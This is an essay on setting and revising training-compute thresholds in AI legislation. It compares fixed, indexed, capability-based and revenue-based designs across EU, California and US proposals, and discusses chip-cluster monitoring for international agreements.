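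The bill's supporters have defended it in more general terms. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Amodei argues for legislation because of the dangers of advanced AI, including biological attacks and loss of human control. Neither is a reason to set the threshold at 10^25 rather than 10^26. The draft has a separate test for blocking a model, which requires a threat of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so a start-up wouldn't lose the right to release its model just because it had used too much compute.

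Some safety advocates had the opposite objection, that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise the draft.

Sacks is right that a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover smaller companies over time. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a training run of that size takes about 7 million chip-hours on H100s. At $2 an hour, that costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can already afford. If computation per dollar improves 1.5× a year, the same run will cost about $2 million in five years. But the difference between thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 is shrinking. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast for 2028, the lower threshold covers 165 models and the higher one covers 81, so choosing the higher one would roughly halve the number of models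 covered, but the number would still not be small.

The best argument for the lower threshold, which its supporters haven't made, is that it covers each capability for longer. A capability that first appears at 10^27 FLOP must need less than a tenth of that compute to fall below 10^26, and less than a hundredth to fall below 10^25. If compute requirements fall 3× a year, this takes 2.1 and 4.2 years respectively; if they fall 10× a year, it takes one year and two. The hundredfold gap that Sacks considers excessive gives regulators that extra time.

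A revenue test like California's would answer much of Sacks's objection, because it would spare small companies most of the cost even with a threshold of 10^25. But it would also exempt a small company that had cheaply reproduced a dangerous capability, and the main reason for the lower threshold is to cover such companies. Congress could instead require every developer above 10^25 to notify the government and run a short set of safety tests, and require frameworks and audits only for large developers or for models that do badly on the tests. This would be close to the filter that Heim and Koessler recommend, and a company able to spend $14 million on training could probably afford it.

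## Ways to revise thresholds as algorithms improve

Lawmakers revising a compute threshold first have to choose between covering a constant number of models, which means raising the threshold, and covering models above a constant level of capability, which means lowering it. A threshold that starts at 10^26 FLOP and rises 5× a year, in line with the largest training runs, would reach 1.25×10^28 FLOP after three years. If it instead fell by a factor of 3 each year, in line with the compute needed to reach a given capability, it would reach 3.7×10^24 FLOP. The two results differ by a factor of more than 3,000.

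The best design also depends on where progress comes from. There are three futures to test each one against:

- **Compute-led progress:** training runs keep growing, but the compute needed for a given capability hardly falls.
- **Open efficiency:** better methods and data spread quickly, so every developer needs less compute for the same result.
- **Large-scale efficiency:** better methods help only very large runs, so the leaders pull ahead and small developers gain little.

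### A fixed threshold with regular reviews

The simplest design sets a number in law and requires someone to reconsider it from time to time. Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do this by delegated act, which changes details of a law without new legislation. Article 51 lists algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency as possible reasons. In an April 2024 article, Lennart Heim objected to the mention of hardware, arguing that cheaper chips let more developers afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP but don't change what the resulting model can do.

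Much of the pressure on the Commission has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted this in 2025 to reduce the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, 2025). *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's research centre, recommended 10^26, arguing that 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk.

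In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The threshold was still 10^25 in late August, when the Center for Data Innovation compared the existing laws. The February note also gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. That would be awkward if the Commission raised the threshold, because it would then have to rely more on those criteria to designate individual models below it.

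California reviews the definitions in its frontier AI law every year but can't change them without the legislature. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page says the department must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It stopped taking public comments for the first review on 1 June 2026. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of reports, gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline. Under an earlier California bill, SB 1047, a state agency would itself have updated the definition each year by regulation, according to the summary on LegiPlex, but the governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

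The department must consider whether developers can tell before training if a definition will apply to them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute meets these criteria better than capability tests do, so the most likely recommendation is probably a different compute threshold or no change. The definition could soon matter more, since the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

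Reviews can correct thresholds in any of the three futures, but only after the fact. If compute requirements fall 3× a year, a yearly review leaves the threshold up to three times too high for the capability it was meant to cover. At Scher's median estimate of 16× a year, the error reaches 16-fold with yearly reviews and fourfold with reviews every six months. Erben and colleagues recommend six-monthly reviews, and suggest publishing a likely range for future thresholds so that a change doesn't surprise developers in the middle of a training run.

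The Institute for Law & AI's comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), warn that state agencies may lack the knowledge or capacity to update definitions well. They recommend a predictable schedule, set procedures, and a competent body with enough resources. Reviewers would still need instructions about what to hold constant. Neither the EU's term "state of the art" nor California's term "frontier" specifies how to treat an old but dangerous capability that has become cheap.

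### A threshold tied to the largest training runs

A threshold can also move automatically. Erben and colleagues describe one option, setting it at a tenth of the compute of the largest known training run. With the largest run at 5×10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5×10^25. If the largest run grew fivefold in a year, the threshold would rise to 2.5×10^26.

Setting the threshold relative to the largest training run would keep the regulator's workload steady. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year will fall within a factor of ten of the largest run. That fits the view of Erben and colleagues that compute thresholds work best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

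The drawback is that models with older capabilities soon fall below the threshold. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in the largest run. With compute-led progress, the threshold rises past that run's compute after about 17 months (ln 10 / ln 5 years). With open efficiency at 3× a year, the compute needed for the capability also falls, so the threshold passes it after only ten months (ln 10 / ln 15 years). With large-scale efficiency, the time is again close to 17 months, because small developers still need nearly as much compute as before.

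A moving threshold also depends on what the leading developers disclose. A company could keep the threshold low for its competitors by keeping its largest run secret, or raise it for everyone by announcing an enormous one. Erben and colleagues suggest basing the threshold on the overall trend in large training runs instead, which would make it harder for one company to influence.

### A threshold that follows efficiency

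To keep covering the same capability, a law could lower its threshold each year by the estimated gain in efficiency. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP that is divided by 3 each year would fall to about 3.7×10^24 FLOP after three years. The table shows what happens if the estimate of 3× was wrong. Its costs assume, as in the previous section, that an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40 per cent of peak speed.

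| True yearly gain | Compute needed after three years for what once took 10^26 | Cost of that run | Error in the indexed threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6× | 2.4×10^25 | $34 million | 6.6 times too low |
| 3× | 3.7×10^24 | $5 million | None |
| 10× | 10^23 | $140,000 | 37 times too high |

If the true rate is 1.6×, the law covers many models weaker than intended. If it is 10×, developers can reproduce the original capability with a small fraction of the compute that triggers the law. Assuming 10× to be safe doesn't solve the problem, because it would lower the threshold to 10^23 whatever the true rate, and many universities and small companies could carry out a run of that size.

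These errors are well within the current uncertainty, since estimates of algorithmic progress in language models range from 1.6× to 60× a year. A legislature that writes a fixed rate into law therefore risks choosing one that is far off. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could pay for their own ablation studies, but running them at the scale of the largest models would be extremely expensive.

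A lower threshold would also cover older models. Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took about 4×10^25 FLOP to train. That is below a threshold of 10^26 but far above one of 3.7×10^24, so the change would cover the model even though it had become no more dangerous. A law could avoid this by comparing each model with the threshold in force when its training began.

With a threshold in effective compute, the legal number stays at 10^26, but a model trained with 10^25 FLOP and methods 20 times as efficient as those of the reference date would count as 2×10^26. If everyone has access to the same methods, this gives the same result as lowering the threshold. If gains depend on scale, adjusting for efficiency can be much more accurate than lowering the threshold, as long as the regulator measures efficiency at the right scale. For example, the gain from dividing compute better between parameters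 and text is about five times as large at 10^24 FLOP as at 10^22, so applying the larger figure to the smaller run would overstate its effective compute about fivefold.

Heim advises against using effective compute in law for now. Regulators would have to choose a measure of performance, which affects the size of the gain, and decide whether to measure before or after post-training. They could not know a model's effective compute before training, because it partly depends on how the finished model performs. Publishing the figure could also reveal how good a company's methods are. Heim thinks effective compute is better suited to companies' own safety policies. He suggests that a standard set of benchmarks might eventually make it usable, much as statisticians use a basket of goods to compare incomes over time.

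These are good reasons not to put effective compute into a statute today. They also apply to an indexed threshold, because someone has to choose the index. Heim also argues that the rate of efficiency gains is only an upper limit on how fast a threshold should fall. If society develops better defences against a capability, regulators may not need to keep covering it and could even raise the threshold.

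### Testing capabilities directly

A law could classify models by what they can do. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. The EU's AI Act already has a version of this. It lets the European Commission designate individual models, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, following criteria in an annex. Commission guidance adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any model this way.

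Capability tests are the only design that could work equally well in all three futures, because they measure what a model can do, however the developer achieved it. But they need a finished model and a reliable test for each danger. Heim points out that evaluations are often imprecise and narrow, while high training compute is a reason for caution even about capabilities nobody has thought to test.

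Regulators also have to decide which models to test. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. If Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 is right, a unit of that size would have more than four models per staff member, not counting smaller ones.

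Public benchmark scores could help narrow the choice. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, to catch developers who under-report it. The same check would find models that a compute threshold misses because better methods let them perform well with little compute. It wouldn't find a model that a company used only internally.

### Looking at the developer's size or spending

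A revenue test like the one in the three state laws is easy to apply and doesn't depend on how efficient training is. It works reasonably well when progress comes mainly from more compute or when efficiency gains appear only at large scale, because dangerous models then mostly come from rich companies. It works badly when efficiency gains are openly available, because a small company can then reproduce what a large one did a few years earlier.

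Spending is a better test than revenue for start-ups that have raised a lot of money but sold little. A test based on total research spending would also cover a company that split its work into many training runs below the compute threshold. Regulators would need to see the company's accounts and agree on what counts as AI research, which is harder than checking revenue.

A minimum cost for a single training run, like the $100 million that New York dropped, is a compute threshold that rises as computation gets cheaper. At the prices used above, $100 million buys about 7×10^25 FLOP. If computation per dollar improves 1.5× a year, it will buy about 5.5×10^26 in five years. A law meant to keep covering the same capability needs a compute threshold that falls as algorithms improve, but a cost test raises it.

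### Counting more of the compute

Changing what counts as training compute can close some loopholes without changing the threshold itself. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four: fine-tuning, reusing an existing model (including distillation), expanding a trained model into a larger one, and using more compute when the model answers questions.

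A threshold that counts only pretraining compute, as Heim preferred in 2024, must be set low enough to allow for improvements made after pretraining. If those improvements are worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in pretraining compute, a regulator who wanted to cover every model as capable as one from a 10^26 FLOP pretraining run without them would need a threshold between 5×10^24 and 2×10^25 FLOP. A 2025 study by Erben, Heim and colleagues recommends counting all compute that directly contributes to updating the released model's parameters, apart from specific exclusions. This rule is better because a developer could otherwise move much of its training into a stage that isn't counted.

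Distillation is harder to account for. A law could add the teacher's training compute to the student's, which would put the 30-billion-parameter student from the previous section above 5×10^26 FLOP. But that rule would also put a spelling checker trained on a thousand of the teacher's sentences above that level. Counting only part of the teacher's compute would avoid this, but nobody has a good way to decide how much to count. If the teacher is another company's closed model, the student's developer may not know the teacher's training compute.

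A simpler rule would require developers to notify the regulator when they deliberately train a general-purpose model on the outputs of a model above the threshold. Nobody would need to know the teacher model's compute. The regulator could then test the student model if its benchmark scores came close to the teacher's.

Wider counting rules help in all three futures, but they don't correct for better algorithms, which reduce the compute needed for a given capability even when all of it is counted. Erben and colleagues also warn that any definition gives developers a reason to design their training around it, so regulators would have to keep revising the rules.

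### Using two thresholds

| Design | Compute-led progress | Open efficiency | Large-scale efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed number between reviews | Covers more models each year | Covers more models but misses cheap copies of dangerous ones | Covers more models, with few dangerous ones below |
| Tied to the largest runs | Steady number of models | Steady number, but old dangers drop out within a year | Steady number, including the newest dangers |
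| Lowered 3× a year | Covers many weak models | Covers the same capability if the rate is right | Covers many weak models |
| Effective compute | Same as a fixed number | Covers the same capability if measured well | Needs a separate measurement at each scale |
| Capability tests | Work if regulators test the right models | Work, but with far more models to test | Work, with few developers to watch |
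| Developer's size or spending | Covers most dangerous models | Misses small developers | Covers most dangerous models |
| Wider counting rules | Cover heavy post-training | Cover some distillation, but not better algorithms | Cover heavy post-training |

A single threshold can't both limit the number of models regulators must evaluate and keep covering models with a given capability as algorithms improve, so a law could use two. An upper threshold, tied to the largest training runs, would select a dozen or so models for thorough evaluation. A lower one would stay fixed or fall slowly, and would trigger only notification and a short set of tests.

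The lower threshold can't keep falling forever, though. At 3× a year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP falls to 1.4×10^23 in six years, and a training run of that size costs about $190,000 at today's prices. Erben and colleagues would lower a threshold only as a last resort and deal with the spread of older capabilities in other ways, which is probably right for capabilities that get this cheap. A regulator can't inspect every developer that has a few hundred thousand dollars to spend, so the years before then are better used for defences, such as finding and fixing software flaws before more people can exploit them.

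### Monitoring chips under an international agreement

The same problem affects international agreements that would limit large training runs by monitoring chips. Governments would need to verify the runs that developers declare and find undeclared ones. For declared runs, Erben and colleagues propose estimating compute both from the hardware used and from the model's size and training data. The two estimates usually agree within a factor of two, so a difference of more than a factor of ten would be evidence of cheating. To find undeclared runs, they suggest keeping a register of large computing clusters, requiring cloud companies to identify their biggest customers, and protecting whistleblowers. They note that most of these methods would need international coordination.

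The size of cluster that governments have to watch follows from the compute needed:

number of chips = training compute / (speed per chip × share of peak speed used × time)

For a run of 100 days on H100 chips at 40 per cent of their peak speed, this gives:

| Training compute | Chips needed |
| --- | --- |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 |
| 3.7×10^24 FLOP | 1,070 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 |

If efficiency improves 3× a year, an agreement that initially covers clusters of 29,000 H100s has to cover clusters of about 1,070 after three years to keep the same capability out of reach. At 10× a year, it has to cover clusters of 29. These smaller clusters are harder to detect. A cluster of 29,000 H100s draws about 40 megawatts with cooling, so it is hard to hide. One with 1,070 draws about 1.5 megawatts and could share a building with ordinary servers, while 29 chips fit in four standard machines. A developer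 willing to train for a year instead of 100 days would need fewer than a third as many chips.

The world's supply of chips is also growing. If its total computing power keeps increasing 3.3× a year while the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, the number of runs reaching that capability that the world's chips could carry out at once grows about tenfold a year, or nearly a thousandfold in three years.

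Falling compute requirements also weaken one of Heim's arguments about evasion. He expects that a developer secretly splitting a next-generation run among cloud companies would need more than ten of them to keep each part below the threshold, which would be hard to arrange unnoticed. But a developer reproducing an older capability may not need to split the run at all, once it fits on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor.

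Monitoring would stay manageable for longer if efficiency gains appeared only at large scale, because small clusters would remain much less useful. If small clusters could also use the gains, governments would have to keep extending the register to smaller clusters. Finding chips that companies bought years earlier is much harder than recording them when they leave the factory, so an agreement would do better to record every advanced chip from the start, even if it initially inspected only the largest data centres.
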